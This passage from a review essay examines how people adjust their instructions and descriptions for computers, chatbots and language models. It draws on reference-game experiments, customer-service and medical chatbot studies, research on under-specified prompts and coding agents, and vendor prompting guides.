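Experimenters should also ask participants what they expect of the computer before the first instruction, with one question about its language and another about its ability to take their viewpoint. Loy and Demberg asked only afterwards, and only about how easy the partner was to understand. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), the basic computer averaged 2.33 and the modern one 2.07. Participants found the basic computer slightly harder to understand, but these ratings don't show that they thought it was worse at taking their viewpoint.

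The main measure would be how often instructors say whose left they mean, along with the number of words they use and whether another person can find the right object from the instruction. Participants must also believe they are really interacting with a partner. In *Conditions guiding coordinative and adaptive dynamics in human interaction (DHB)*, Roche, Duran and colleagues had people give instructions such as "Put the paperclip in the cauldron on the stop sign", which could mean that the paperclip was already in the cauldron or that it should go there. Saying "the paperclip that's in the cauldron" removes the ambiguity, but only participants who truly believed they were interacting with someone made the effort to be clear.

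None of this would show whether expectations have changed over time. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment years apart with the same requests, voices and proportion of fillers. Repeating Duran's original version would be a good start, because a reversed result couldn't be due to a new design.

Loy and Demberg collected the data for their third experiment six months before the release of ChatGPT, and they expected people to become even more egocentric with computers as AI improved. Repeating the experiment with the 2022 materials would test that prediction, but people used to chat assistants might no longer see the "modern" computer as modern.

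## Describing unfamiliar figures to a computer and to a language model

An abstract figure has no commonly known name, as a stapler does, so whoever describes it has to suggest what it looks like. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) quote a director from the 1986 tangram game who said that one figure resembled somebody trying to climb stairs. This is an *analogical* description, which compares the figure to something familiar. A *geometric* description names the figure's shapes and their positions, for example "a diamond above a big triangle".

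People use fewer comparisons and more geometry when they think they are describing a figure to a computer. In two experiments from 2026, people also used more words with a language model than with another person, even though nobody had told them which one they were paired with. They were therefore responding to how the model behaved, or to what they guessed from its behaviour.

### Why a comparison shrinks and a list of shapes doesn't

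Tangrams have no standard names, and two people often describe the same silhouette in completely different ways, as *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) points out. People still pick the right figure out of 12 about 80% of the time with dialogue and 77% without it, compared with 8% by guessing. So most first descriptions work, but they are long.

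People's first descriptions of an unfamiliar figure are long because the director has to get the matcher to see the figure in a particular way as well as pick it out. Once the two have a *conceptual pact*, psychologists' term for a temporary agreement about how to see something, a short name like "the climber" is enough.

A geometric description is probably harder to shorten. All tangrams consist of the same seven pieces, so "two big triangles" doesn't rule out any of them, and the director has to keep saying where the triangles are. A director who doubts that a machine could recognize a climber in the figure may therefore have to give a long description in every round. But a literal listener that can identify a triangle can at least begin to interpret a geometric description.

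### Fewer comparisons for a supposed computer

In *Conceptual Effects of Audience Design in Human–Computer and Human–Human Dialogue*, a Wizard-of-Oz study, Schmader and Horton (2019) had participants identify unfamiliar images for a human partner or for what they believed was a computer dialogue application. Participants used a larger share of geometric descriptions with the computer. Purely analogical descriptions made up 18% of those given to the human and 8% of those given to the computer.

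One would expect this adjustment from people who think a computer takes them literally. It concerns the kind of detail they give rather than the amount. Even with the human, though, more than four-fifths of the descriptions were not pure comparisons. When participants thought a machine was listening, they relied somewhat more on a kind of description that they were already using with people.

The type of feedback the partner gave may also have mattered. Participants made purely analogical descriptions 18% of the time when the feedback was minimal and 10% when it was what the researchers call conceptual, a difference that just missed significance (p = .051). The effect of the partner didn't depend on the type of feedback. The researchers also found no change in the use of comparisons over the course of the task, so this measure gave no sign that participants became more confident in the computer.

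Afterwards, participants sorted the images into groups without a partner. Those who had described them to the computer relied more on shape. Their idea of what a machine could understand had affected how they saw the images, at least for a while. An instructor who starts with shapes because she thinks the computer needs them may then be less likely to notice that the figure looks like a climber.

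People don't always make this much effort for a computer. Peña and colleagues (2023) compared egocentric and othercentric descriptions in *Audience Design and Egocentrism in Reference Production during Human-Computer Dialogue*. According to the article's announcement, *IJHCS article published!*, people who saw the computer more as a tool spoke more egocentrically, while those who saw it as a dialogue partner were about as egocentric and othercentric as people talking to a human. *Talking to…uh…um…Machines* (2025) cites the article as evidence that users sometimes choose language less suited to a computer.

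Peña's finding is relevant to the claim that people say too much to literal machines. Someone who regards a computer as a tool may describe shapes it doesn't need and still omit something it does need, like the woman who describes every turn on the way to the kitchen but forgets to ask for a clean mug.

### Tangrams with GPT-5

Experiments with a real language model lose the main advantage of a Wizard-of-Oz study, because the model and the human partner behave differently.

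In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 109 students who had each played a matching game with either another student or GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can interpret images as well as text. They also had copies of GPT-5 play with each other. Each pair saw a grid of ten tangrams that looked roughly like people. The partners took turns as director and matcher for five blocks of ten rounds, and each figure came up once per block. They couldn't discuss a description, but after every round both saw the figure the director had meant and the one the matcher had picked.

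| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block | Purely analogical descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 68% |
| Student and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | falling to about 30 | 24% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | 5% |

The 30 words are an average over both partners' descriptions, and GPT-5 wrote half of those. If GPT-5 averaged 50 words and the students 10, the result would be 30, even though the students were nearly as brief as they were with each other. Jones and colleagues report that people wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people, but the averages for whole pairs don't show how much longer. Accuracy also combines both partners' mistakes, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 misread a student and how often a student misread GPT-5.

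The students weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The instructions used only the word "partner", and those paired with GPT-5 first had to wait for a while, as if the program were looking for another person. When the researchers asked at the end, 83% of those who had played with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI, as did 12% of those with a human partner. The students worked this out from the way GPT-5 played, so the experiment can't show how being told that their partner was an AI would have affected their descriptions.

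Students may have written more to GPT-5 for several reasons. Nearly half of the descriptions failed in the first block, and a director who has just seen a failure has good reason to add detail. In every other round, the students also read GPT-5's long descriptions, and Dunn and Cai found that people over-specify more when their partner does. The students may also have guessed that their partner was an AI and thought that an AI needs more explanation. Only this last reason depends on their beliefs about machines in general.

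The students used what they learned. When they directed GPT-5, their descriptions shared more words with the pair's previous description of the same figure if that description had worked. The same was true when two students or two copies of GPT-5 worked together, but not reliably when GPT-5 directed a student. Students who found a phrase that worked therefore couldn't count on GPT-5 to use it.

In a second experiment with 142 participants, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, be very brief and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its partners now thought it was human 59% of the time, compared with 12% under the original instructions. Pairs that included GPT-5 used about as few words as two humans did, but they still reused fewer words. They were only slightly more accurate than before and still far less accurate than two humans, so long messages had not been the main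 obstacle.

Copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions understood each other very well and were just as brief. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a similar way of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. This is plausible because a director who says "leaping dancer" relies on the matcher to see a dancer too. If it is right, an instructor can do everything well and still fail because the phrase that comes naturally to her doesn't help the model identify the figure.

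### Baskets with GPT-5.2

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let partners discuss each description. The director saw 12 baskets in a certain order and described them in a text chat. The matcher, whose set also included a few decoys, had to put the same baskets in that order. Each pair did this four times. The partners kept their roles throughout, so the director's descriptions can be separated from the matcher's, unlike in the tangram experiment.

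Zeng and colleagues recruited 103 people online, with an average age of 47, and used GPT-5.2 to fill the other places in the pairs. They told people that their partner would be either a human or an AI, without saying which, and told GPT-5.2 never to reveal that it was an AI. The last column of the table counts only the content words in the director's descriptions, apparently for all 12 baskets together.

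| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round (percentage points) | Change in descriptive words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 | −36.6 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | below 80% | −1.1 (not reliable) | −32.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 | −37.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 | −1.8 (not reliable) |

Human directors shortened their descriptions at almost the same rate whether the matcher was a person or GPT-5.2, by about three words per basket in each round. As the descriptions got shorter, accuracy rose to over 90% with human matchers but stayed the same with GPT-5.2, where first-round accuracy had been the lowest of the four pairings. So people may shorten repeated descriptions out of habit, or because they are tired of typing, whether or not their partner understands them better.

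Directors still used about 100 more descriptive words per round for GPT-5.2 than for a person, or about eight more per basket. Many of the extra words may have been replies to GPT-5.2's repeated requests for confirmation, since the count includes phrases directors added later in the conversation. The difference therefore doesn't show that they set out to tell it more.

One director first called a basket the other rabbit basket, the one looking into the camera. GPT-5.2 placed it and asked whether it had two little feet and a pink nose. In the next round, the director mentioned the rabbit's red eyes, and GPT-5.2 asked about the feet again. In the third round, the director mentioned both the eyes and the feet, and GPT-5.2 asked nothing. By the fourth, the description was down to "the front facing rabbit with feet". Zeng and colleagues note that the basket was distinctive, so mentioning the feet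 was probably more detail than was needed. The director had learned to include them because of GPT-5.2's unnecessary questions.

GPT-5.2 may have asked questions so often because of its instructions, which told it to plan a question for every basket and, if only one basket seemed to fit, to use the question to confirm a distinctive feature. The instructions also said to ask only if necessary, but a model with this prompt does not fairly represent how much confirmation language models ask for by default. The director might have said just as many extra words to a matcher who had the same habit but was believed to be human.

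People also changed how they dealt with GPT-5.2 when it was the director. Some matchers began by asking it to clarify, then seemed to realize that this didn't help and gave up. In the second round of one dialogue, a matcher asked four questions in a row about the band around a basket. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described the wrong basket, and the matcher just typed "done".

After the last round, directors rated how well their partner had understood them. Human matchers averaged 4.5 out of 5 and GPT-5.2 averaged 2.6. On a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human), directors put GPT-5.2 at 11 and human matchers at 74. They knew from the start that their partner could be a human or an AI, so some may have looked for signs of an AI from the beginning. But as in the tangram game, they formed their opinion of their particular partner by playing with it.

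The two experiments had different results when copies of a model worked together. Copies of GPT-5 reached 99% accuracy with the tangrams, while copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77% with the baskets, partly because the director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Jones and colleagues had GPT-5 reason a little before each answer, while Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning off in GPT-5.2 to get quick replies. When Zeng and colleagues turned it on, accuracy in the fourth round was between 92% and 100%, but they ran each setting only once or twice. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) also reports that language models can succeed in reference games without forming conceptual pacts. The low accuracy with human partners may therefore apply only to these 2025 models at these settings.

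### The partner's label and the partner's behaviour

When a person guesses from long, odd descriptions that her partner is an AI, she may be reacting to the descriptions, to the guess or to both. An experimenter can separate the two by showing some people the wrong label for their partner. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, did this with a simple word game. Two players each type a word at the same moment, see both words, and try again, without reusing a word, until they type the same one.

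Twenty people in the United Kingdom were each due to play 16 games of up to 16 rounds. Their partner was a person in half the games and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in the other half. For each kind of partner, the screen labelled the partner correctly in half the games and incorrectly in the rest. The table shows the games that remained after the researchers removed incomplete and suspiciously short ones.

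| Real partner | Label on the screen | Games | Games in which the players matched | Average rounds needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | person | 50 | 76% | 6.8 |
| Person | AI | 39 | 79% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | person | 67 | 67% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | AI | 72 | 75% | 8.5 |

Players needed two more rounds with GPT-4o than with a person, and the players' words were less closely related to their partner's previous word. The label made no reliable difference to either measure.

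In one game, the player typed "sunshine" and GPT-4o typed "cellar". Next, the player typed "stairs" and GPT-4o typed "rays". Each had moved towards the other's previous word, so their words still didn't match. They both typed "door" in the seventh round. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed how readily GPT-4o moved towards their words, so they stayed near their own and waited for it to reach them. That would be a sensible strategy, but if players had used it, their words should have been closer to their own previous words with GPT-4o than with a person, and they were not reliably closer. Players may simply have found GPT-4o's words harder to connect with.

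This is the most direct evidence that people can adapt to a language model's behaviour without being influenced by what they think it is. But with only 20 players, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the label. It is also unclear what the label should have changed, because someone who thinks computers are literal has a reason to describe a figure by its shapes but no particular reason to follow "sunshine" with one word instead of another. Schmader and Horton's participants did respond to what they thought their partner was, in a task where a computer might well miss a resemblance.

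### How soon experience takes over

In *Adapting to the Unfamiliar*, Sodacı and Küntay (2025) had people describe the meanings of words in a guessing game, playing one round with a robot and one with a human. Both audiences guessed right half the time, with right and wrong guesses in random order. The researchers looked at what kinds of description people gave, such as definitions or categories, and at how specific and how common their words were. People's adjustments developed as they gained experience of the conversation and didn't follow a fixed pattern.

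The guesses were right or wrong at random, so participants couldn't learn which descriptions worked. If they changed their approach after a wrong guess, they were reacting to feedback unrelated to their wording, like the Bremen users who gave up a good instruction after a speech recognition error.

People seem to change what they say more quickly when feedback shows that something is wrong. Many of the Bremen users dropped a goal description after a single error. Ostrand's students made any adjustments within the first two rounds, and Zeng's rabbit director had added the feet by the third. In Schmader and Horton's experiment, by contrast, the use of comparisons didn't change over the task. A director who succeeds by describing shapes to a computer has little reason to try a comparison, just as Ostrand's students had little reason to try "couch" once "sofa" had worked.

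If so, instructors who overestimate a machine will soon correct themselves, provided they notice its mistakes, while those who underestimate it may keep giving too much detail as long as this works. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Jones's and Zeng's participants rated their partner only at the end, so it isn't clear when their opinions changed, or whether some changed their wording without changing their opinion. Opinion may not be the only influence, since Dunn and Cai found that people's copying of a partner's redundant words depended both on how competent they thought the partner was and on how far the interaction had progressed.

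A machine could correct an instructor who underestimates it by showing how much it understands. The second Bremen robot did something like this when it described the scene before the first instruction. In the tangram game, if the director described a figure as a long list of triangles, the matcher could ask, "the one climbing stairs?", and the director would know that she can describe the figure that way next time.

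## Customers writing to a chatbot and to a human agent

People who contact a company through a chat window have a problem of their own to solve, unlike most participants in experiments. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Zhang and Yu of Amazon compared messages that real customers sent to human agents with those sent to an assistant built on a language model. They found that customers were curter with the assistant, but their messages to it were about as informative.

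Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six scales. Zhang and Yu report only relative differences because the conversations are private.

| Scale | Messages to human agents, compared with messages to the assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 5.3% higher | < .001 |
| Politeness and formality | 14.5% higher | < .001 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 1.4% higher | .038 |
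| Informativeness | 0.5% lower | .535 |
| Explicitness | 0.5% lower | .399 |
| Intensity of emotion | 0.9% lower | .258 |

Informativeness here means giving detailed or actionable information, and explicitness means stating the request clearly. Messages to the assistant scored higher on both scales, but the differences were tiny and not statistically significant.

An example from the paper shows how a message can be curt without losing detail. In the polite version, a customer says hello, explains that he is planning a trip to Paris next month, and asks for help finding good flights and hotels, in 21 words. The terse version, "paris next month. flights hotels?", has five words but still gives the destination, the month and the two things he wants. Neither version mentions his budget or how many people are travelling, so the two are about equally under-specified.

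The results therefore do not support the claim that people say too little to machines that seem capable. They look more like Brennan's finding that people gave a simulated computer fewer acknowledgments.

### What a score for informativeness can miss

The null result for informativeness is fairly precise. If Zhang and Yu used a standard test, a difference of 0.5% with a p-value of .535 implies a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so messages to human agents would be at most about 1% more informative on average. Since the sample was evidently large enough, the main doubt is about what the scale measures.

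Claude judged whether each message, on its own, contained "actionable or detailed information", without information about what the agent would need to help. If a customer describes a late parcel at length but doesn't say which of his three orders he means, the message may still score well. Nobody scored whether messages were under-specified. A single missing fact may also be too small to change a score on a five-point scale.

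An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same person tutored both sessions. Afterwards, 14 students said they had behaved no differently with the two tutors. Seven said they had been more explicit with the "AI" because they expected a human to work out more of what they needed. Three said they had been less explicit with it, including one who expected the AI to organize his thoughts for him. These are self-reports, and Vu and colleagues didn't check whether the students believed the labels. But if Amazon's customers differed in the same way, some could have explained too much to the assistant and others too little without changing the average much.

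The customers also weren't randomly assigned to a human or to the assistant. People may take simple questions to a chatbot and complicated ones to a person, or reach a person only after a chatbot has failed them. If human agents received more of the complicated problems, which take more explaining, equal scores for informativeness could mean that their customers left out a larger share of what mattered. The difference in politeness is harder to explain this way, although customers who choose to talk to a person may be more polite to begin with.

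Zhang and Yu also describe messages to the assistant as shorter, but they report no word counts. They suggest that customers see chatbots as less socially sensitive or less able to interpret nuance. They didn't ask customers what they believed about the assistant, and the scores measure only how people wrote.

### Symptom reports for a chatbot and a doctor

The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes how Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues had 500 people write reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Participants believed that either a chatbot or a doctor would read their report. Reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging how urgently the writer needed treatment, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

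This is evidence that people under-specify for a chatbot. Everyone wrote about the same two conditions, so it is less of a concern that customers' problems differ, as they do in Zhang and Yu's comparison. The reports for the chatbot were only slightly shorter, averaging 229 characters against 256, a difference of about five words. The university's account doesn't include a measure of how much less suitable they were, so it is hard to tell how often the missing words would have changed a decision.

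Both studies could be right. A customer's opening message mainly has to show what kind of help he wants, and he can expect the agent to ask for the rest. A symptom report has to contain enough for a medical judgement, and a person who doesn't know which symptoms matter can easily leave out an important one. The researchers recommend that chatbots ask for missing details.

Kunde's explanation is that many people think an AI only matches standard patterns and can't understand what is particular about their case. If so, they leave details out because they think the machine can't use them. Someone who trusted the machine to fill the gaps might write the same report for the opposite reason.

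Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters news story, describes a study led by the University of Oxford in which people in Britain received one of ten medical scenarios and had to decide what to do, some with a chatbot's help. The researchers examined about 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave incomplete or wrong information, though the chatbots also made mistakes. One person with the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told her to go to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. The difference in wording was important but so small that the two messages would probably get the same score for informativeness.

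Because the researchers had written the scenarios, they could see what people left out. But nobody described the symptoms to a doctor, so the study doesn't show that people leave out more when they write to a chatbot than to a doctor.

### An employee behind the chatbot

Zhang and Yu cite an earlier study that did assign customers at random, *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023). It took place on a telecommunications company's website, where a chatbot called Lisa introduced itself as automated, but employees behind the scenes answered whatever it couldn't. The study ran for two weeks in February 2019 and split 8,966 customers into four groups. One group read in the welcome message that if Lisa didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message". Another saw a similar notice when an employee stepped in, a third saw both notices, and the fourth saw neither.

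The researchers then repeated the comparison online with 288 people, who all had to ask about the same unexpectedly high phone bill. This time no employee took part, and a program supplied every reply.

| Notice about employees | Words per message, real customers | Words per message, online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| In the welcome message | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 10.6 |
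| Both | 8.9 | 12.3 |

The notice in the welcome message made real customers' messages about 23% longer. The later notice hardly changed the average length, probably because the average included messages customers had written before seeing the notice, and more than a third of those due to see it never did.

Many of the additional words carried little information. Gnewuch and colleagues also measured the share of function words, such as "the", "my" and "to", which rose from 35% to 40% when the welcome message included the notice. Function words therefore made up roughly one of the 1.6 words that customers added to each message. The rest may have been useful details or greetings. The researchers contrast a customer who types "wrong bill" with one who reports the same problem in a full sentence, saying that the monthly bill has arrived and must be wrong.

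The notice may have suggested that the chatbot was limited, but that doesn't seem to be why customers wrote more. The researchers tested this in another experiment with 410 people, in which some notices said only that a colleague would help "if the situation requires". These notices had the same effect as the original ones. In the phone bill experiment, people's opinions of the agent's competence and warmth didn't explain the difference either.

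Concern about making a good impression helped to explain the effect of a notice on how people wrote. People who had seen a notice reported more of this concern, and those who reported more of it wrote in a fuller, more natural style. By the paper's estimates, however, the concern accounts for only about a third of the effect of the notice in the welcome message. People also answered the questions about their concern after the chat, so writing carefully may have made them feel more concerned.

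People can therefore write more to a human without thinking that the human needs more information. They may just want to avoid looking rude or careless. A similar reason could explain why Bennett's participants said so much to the robot they thought a person was operating.

The fuller messages weren't easier for the chatbot to handle, and a short one like "wrong bill" may well have worked better. The chatbot answered only when it was more than 95% confident that it had recognized the customer's intent, and passed everything else to an employee. With the notice in the welcome message, employees had to answer an average of 1.03 times per chat, compared with 0.74 without it. Some customers asked for a person once they knew there was one, but only about 3% of all chats contained such a request.

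### Training on messages written for people

Companies often train chatbots on old conversations between customers and employees. If customers write to the chatbot in a different style, it has to interpret messages unlike those it was trained on. Zhang and Yu tested two remedies on a task called *intent detection*, in which a model reads a customer's first message and matches it to one of a fixed list of kinds of help.

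They trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on 13,000 first messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They also had Claude rewrite the training messages in a terse style and in a polished one, and trained more copies of the model on the results.

| Training messages | Politeness, compared with the originals | Accuracy on messages to chatbots, compared with the originals |
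|---|---|---|
| Terse rewrites | −18.7% | −2.6% |
| Polished rewrites | +67.5% | −1.8% |
| Originals and both kinds of rewrite | +44.5% | +2.9% |

Only the mixture improved accuracy. The changes are relative, and Zhang and Yu don't give the starting accuracy. If the first model classified 80% of the messages correctly, a 2.9% gain would mean about 31 more correct answers out of 1,357.

Surprisingly, terse training messages made the model worse at understanding curt customers. Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs to be trained on a range of styles. Another reason may be that the rewrites exaggerated how tersely customers write to chatbots. Compared with messages to human agents, real messages to the assistant scored about 5% lower on grammar and 1% lower on variety of vocabulary, but the terse rewrites scored 16% and 13% lower.

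The mixture may have succeeded because it contained more messages than any of the three sets it combined, rather than because it was more varied. The experiment had no equally large set in a single style to compare it with. The mixture also seems to have been unbalanced. Equal parts of the three sets would have raised the politeness score by about 16%, not 44.5%, so unless the reported figure is wrong, polished rewrites must have made up at least two-thirds of the mixture.

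The other remedy was to change the customer's message before it reached the model, without changing the model itself. If a message scored 2 or less for grammar, politeness or vocabulary, Claude rewrote it in the style of messages to human agents. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. Zhang and Yu suspect that rewriting can remove or obscure clues to what the customer wants. Turning a fragment into a full sentence also means choosing one interpretation of it. In the paper's example of a polished rewrite, a request for "good" flights and hotels became a request for "the best deals", although Claude was instructed not to add anything.

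A company that has only conversations between people can reasonably try adding rewrites in several styles to its training data, but should be wary of polishing what customers type. It should also test the model on real messages to a chatbot as soon as it has some. Zhang and Yu didn't test their first model on messages to human agents, so it isn't clear how much the change in style reduced its accuracy.

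Messages from simulated customers are a poor substitute for these real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people with language models playing the part of users, and found the models consistently polite while people were mostly neutral. Tests with simulated customers may therefore overstate how well a chatbot handles real ones.

A chatbot that understands a curt customer may still serve him less well than it serves a polite one. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), researchers simulated 18,000 conversations about cooking and found that changing the user's style of politeness could increase the amount of information in a reply by 20% to 40%. The users were simulated, so this doesn't show how much real customers lose by being blunt. A test of intent detection would miss this difference in the replies, because it checks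 only whether the model recognized the request.

Lisa handled short requests better than full sentences, the opposite of the problem that worried Zhang and Yu. How customers wrote to it also depended on one sentence in its welcome message. A company that starts telling customers about the employees behind its chatbot may therefore need to retest the chatbot, even if nothing else has changed.

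## Prompts that leave requirements out, and guides that say how much to write

A company can replace the language model behind its product overnight, and people who knew what the old model understood may keep writing prompts for that one, relying on an outdated partner model. The new model may do things unasked that the old one had to be told to do, or stop doing things that users never thought to request.

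Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested what happens when a prompt, the written instruction to a language model, leaves out requirements. They provide much less evidence about why people omit them.

### Sixty requirements, half of them unstated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They focused mainly on developers, whose prompts have to work for many users. The developer of a travel adviser may ask for a friendly tone and forbid the model to handle bookings, but never mention visas or the weather. A customer who asks for a week in China in July may then get a friendly itinerary that doesn't warn her she needs a visa.

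The researchers drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from prompts they found online. GPT-4o generated the others, either by predicting what could go wrong or by analyzing smaller models' mistakes. A requirement stayed on the list if at least one of three people considered it important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 and left out the rest. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement was stated equally often.

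Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3, all now old. On average, the models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt didn't state it. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs, which the researchers count as guessing it.

| Unstated requirements | Share that models guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format, such as starting with a summary | 70.7% |
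| Conditional, such as warning about the weather | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |

Almost everyone wants a summary at the top, so companies have probably trained their models to provide one. A weather warning is useful only for some trips, and models are more likely to leave it out.

The 41.1% depends on the list and on the strict threshold, so it is not a general rate. For example, a model that mentioned visas in 95 of 100 itineraries would not count as having guessed the requirement. Because the researchers themselves removed the requirements, the study shows how models handle omissions, but not how many requirements real prompts leave out.

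The last row of the table is evidence of over-specification, since models would have met nearly two-thirds of the requirements in existing prompts without explicit instructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers struggle to identify which requirements they need to state. But some of these instructions may be left over from when the prompts were used with older models that needed them.

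### The cost of stating everything

Stating every requirement may not fully solve the problem, because models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt contained many. When a prompt contained only one, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also neglected ones with no obvious conflict, such as using analogies and examples.

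Adding a requirement to a prompt makes the model more likely to meet it but can make the model fail to meet another. The researchers used a program to search for the best set of requirements to include in prompts for Llama 3.3. On average, the program dropped more than half of the requirements and made the prompts 41% to 45% shorter, and the model's accuracy on the full list rose by 3.8%. Leaving out a requirement can therefore be the right decision if the model meets it anyway.

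However, a developer who leaves a requirement out relies on the model's default behavior, which may change. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates changed little or improved the results, but performance fell in 22.9% of cases. For unstated requirements, it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write it.

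In May, a developer could leave "make it easy to skim" out of a prompt because GPT-4o did this anyway, but in August the same prompt needed the instruction. An instruction that is redundant today may therefore be worth keeping in case the model changes, provided the prompt isn't already so long that the model fails to meet other requirements.

Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary users have less reason to worry about this. They usually need one good answer, and they can easily ask again if the first lacks something.

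### Fault reports with the details removed

Some omissions are harder for a model to fill. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real reports of software problems, each detailed enough for an expert to fix the problem, and had GPT-4o write shorter, vaguer versions. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, then tried to fix the problems using the full report, the short one, or the short one with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

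All six models solved more problems when they asked questions than when they didn't, by up to 74%, but fewer than with the full report. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The researchers had to instruct the models to ask questions to get these results. Without that instruction, the models seldom asked any, and only two were good at telling a short report from a complete one.

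Yang's models could often guess what a typical reader would want. Here the missing details included error messages and code that the person reporting the problem had seen, which a model can't guess from common sense. An agent can sometimes recover them by running the program and reproducing the error. It may also have seen the original report in training. Qwen 3 Coder filled in some of the missing information from what it already knew, but that knowledge wouldn't help with a new fault.

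The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary omissions, because people who leave out something important may still paste in the error message. When the researchers compared their short versions with under-specified reports that people had written, the real reports contained more code, error messages and references to particular files.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, but *Asking What Matters* (2026) still describes agents as brittle when instructions are incomplete, despite rapid improvements. The paper uses 700 under-specified coding tasks to study which kinds of missing information matter most for success. Counting missing requirements doesn't capture this difference.

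### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompting guides for their models. The guides mostly advise developers and contain few measurements, but they show how the companies expect each model to handle incomplete instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* warned that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred more of what users meant. Anthropic gave a similar warning in its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models.

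Later guides include OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* and *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. The newest are OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all current Claude models.

| Company and model | What the model does with an incomplete instruction | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | infers unstated rules less than earlier models did | explicit rules on what to do and what not to do |
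| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | is better at inferring the goal and how much work the user wants | context, firm limits and criteria for success, but often not every step |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | may propose a next step and wait for confirmation | the outcome, which decisions need the user, and permission to make reasonable assumptions |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | follows instructions more precisely than earlier models did | a request for anything "above and beyond" |
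| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | does not infer requests that the user didn't make | how far each instruction applies |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | follows brief instructions well, but occasionally takes actions nobody requested | a short instruction, the reason for it and its limits |
| Anthropic, current models in general | may only suggest changes when the user wanted them made | specific instructions, including a request for any extras |

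Models have not moved steadily from reading prompts literally to inferring what they leave out. OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as a significant advance on GPT-4o, yet it was the more literal of the two. A user who assumed that a more capable model needs less instruction would have been wrong about GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.8, and at least partly right about GPT-5.6. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is especially literal when set to spend less effort on a task. A model's capability is separate from how much it infers, and a user can easily judge one correctly and the other wrongly.

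Following instructions literally has advantages, too. OpenAI said one clear sentence was almost always enough to correct GPT-4.1 when it did something unexpected. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 well suited to carefully written prompts where developers want predictable behaviour.

The clearest change in the advice is about how finely to spell out the steps of a task. OpenAI told developers using GPT-5.5 to describe the result they wanted and avoid step-by-step guidance unless the exact path mattered. Anthropic warned that detailed instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests with GPT-5.6, leaner prompts improved scores by about 10% to 15%, although OpenAI cautions that results will vary.

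Both companies still want users to state their requirements. The newer advice is to name the goal and its limits, and to leave more of the method to the model. The Bremen participants who typed "drive 1 meter ahead" gave the method instead of the goal.

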